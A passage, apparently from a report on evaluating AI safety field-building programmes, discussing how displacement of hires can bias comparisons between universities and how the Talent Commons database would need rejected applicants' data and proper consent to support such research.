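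Group members may take jobs that other people would otherwise have filled, which could badly distort a comparison between universities with groups and universities still waiting for one. If the number of jobs is fixed, ten extra hires from universities with groups mean ten fewer from elsewhere. If all ten losses fall on the waiting universities, researchers will see a gap of 20 hires even though the field has gained nobody. To detect this, they would also need to track the total number of jobs.

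### Talent Commons and consent

All of these designs require knowing what happened to people a group didn't admit. Talent Commons, the shared database that Kairos is building, could help. People will be able to see their full profile, add to it and leave the database at any time.

To be useful for research, the database would need to include rejected applicants and the date and result of each application. A list of only participants would have the same faults as the groups' own lists. Introductory courses would also have to contribute data, since many of their applicants never apply to anything larger.

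Someone who lets employers see their profile hasn't necessarily agreed to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters warns programmes against simply reusing old application scores for research, because they collected those scores to choose participants. They should either ask past applicants for consent to the new use or formally document why they have a legitimate interest in the data. In either case, researchers should work without names and report nothing about individuals. For future rounds, Thomas-Walters recommends adding a consent checkbox to the application form.

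If organisers ask applicants for consent to be tracked in a career database only after announcing their decisions, rejected applicants may refuse more often, leaving the comparison group incomplete from the start. Asking everyone beforehand avoids this, but people can still leave the database later. Those who give up on AI safety have the least reason to stay in it, so researchers would also need permission to check public profiles.
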